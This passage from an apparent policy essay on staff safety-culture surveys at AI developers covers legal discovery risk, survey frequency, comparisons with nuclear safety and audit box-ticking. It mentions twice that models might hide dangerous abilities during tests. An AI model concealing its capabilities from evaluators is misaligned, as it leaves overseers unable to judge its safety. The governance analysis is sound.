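A company's lawyers may advise against writing down that testers are afraid, because the record would be damaging evidence if an accident followed. American courts can generally order a company to hand over internal documents that bear on a lawsuit, and California's case against OpenAI shows that a state may make a developer's culture an issue in court.

A developer that avoids the survey would still face legal risk, because staff can testify about what they told their managers, and their messages may survive. The most damaging record is of a warning that nobody acted on. A record of a trigger, a hold and a completed repair at least shows that the company took the warning seriously. It is unclear how courts would treat such records from an AI developer.

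Companies can sometimes keep an investigation confidential by having lawyers run it to give legal advice. But a company could lose that protection if it shares the findings with staff or outside assessors, and frightened employees may not trust a lawyer who represents their employer. A developer would do better to record the facts and the corrective action in an ordinary document and keep legal advice in a separate one.

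Regulators could also make honesty less risky for companies. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That principle does not cover survey results, but the AI Office could state that it will treat a bad result the same way if the company acts on it promptly.

### Annual surveys are slow

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so a developer might release three models between annual surveys. They also note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth that fast can create departments that did not exist at the last survey.

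Quarterly questions and extra rounds after major events shorten the gap between measurements. More frequent full surveys would tire staff and leave the company no time to fix problems before the next one. Fear also tends to outlast work on a single model. Testers who saw a colleague demoted in March will probably remember it in September, even if they have moved to a different system.

A company needs reporting channels and people who can stop work immediately, because it can't use a survey to find out about something that went wrong yesterday.

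### Nuclear hazards are better understood

AI developers know much less about how their systems can fail than reactor engineers know about theirs. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, and that this approach may not work for AI if some harms are irreversible or global. Capabilities may also improve unpredictably, and models might hide dangerous abilities during tests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that AI developers need to go beyond the best practices of the most reliable organisations in older industries.

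In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is so new that developers must reinvent safety. They argue that people often knew about the hazards before past disasters, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They see similar conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news".

For staff surveys, Kroll and colleagues have the better argument. A company can find out whether an engineer would report something odd without having a complete theory of how models fail. When hazards are poorly understood, a doubt she can't explain may be the only warning, so it matters more that she feels able to voice it.

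The objection is much stronger against treating a good survey score as evidence that a model is safe. Even fearless testers with plenty of time may miss a dangerous ability that a model hides. A developer can therefore justify a hold by a low score, but should never count a high score as a reason to release.

### Paperwork can replace judgement

Kroll and colleagues also make one of the best arguments against this whole design, warning that people can carry out risk management as an end in itself, so that it no longer reduces risk. They count some audits and documentation of AI models among the industry's unproven rituals. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar failure at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. It had risk registers and incident procedures but left known software weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

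A safety-culture programme could easily go the same way. Managers would learn which words satisfy the auditors, and staff would see the programme as another form to fill in. Audits also take time that safety researchers could spend on models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* accepts that auditors can annoy people and delay releases, but argues that such a delay may be in the company's own interest.

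The design should limit the damage because the questionnaire is short, most triggers lead first to a conversation or a simple check, and nobody can close an action by submitting slides. The committee could also review the process every year and drop any question, report or meeting that has not changed a decision in two years. It should exempt the questions about retaliation and altered results, which are worth asking even if the answer is usually no.

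The committee also has to use its own judgement. If every score is good but three experienced testers resign in a month, no trigger in the table applies, but the chair should still call them and ask why they left.
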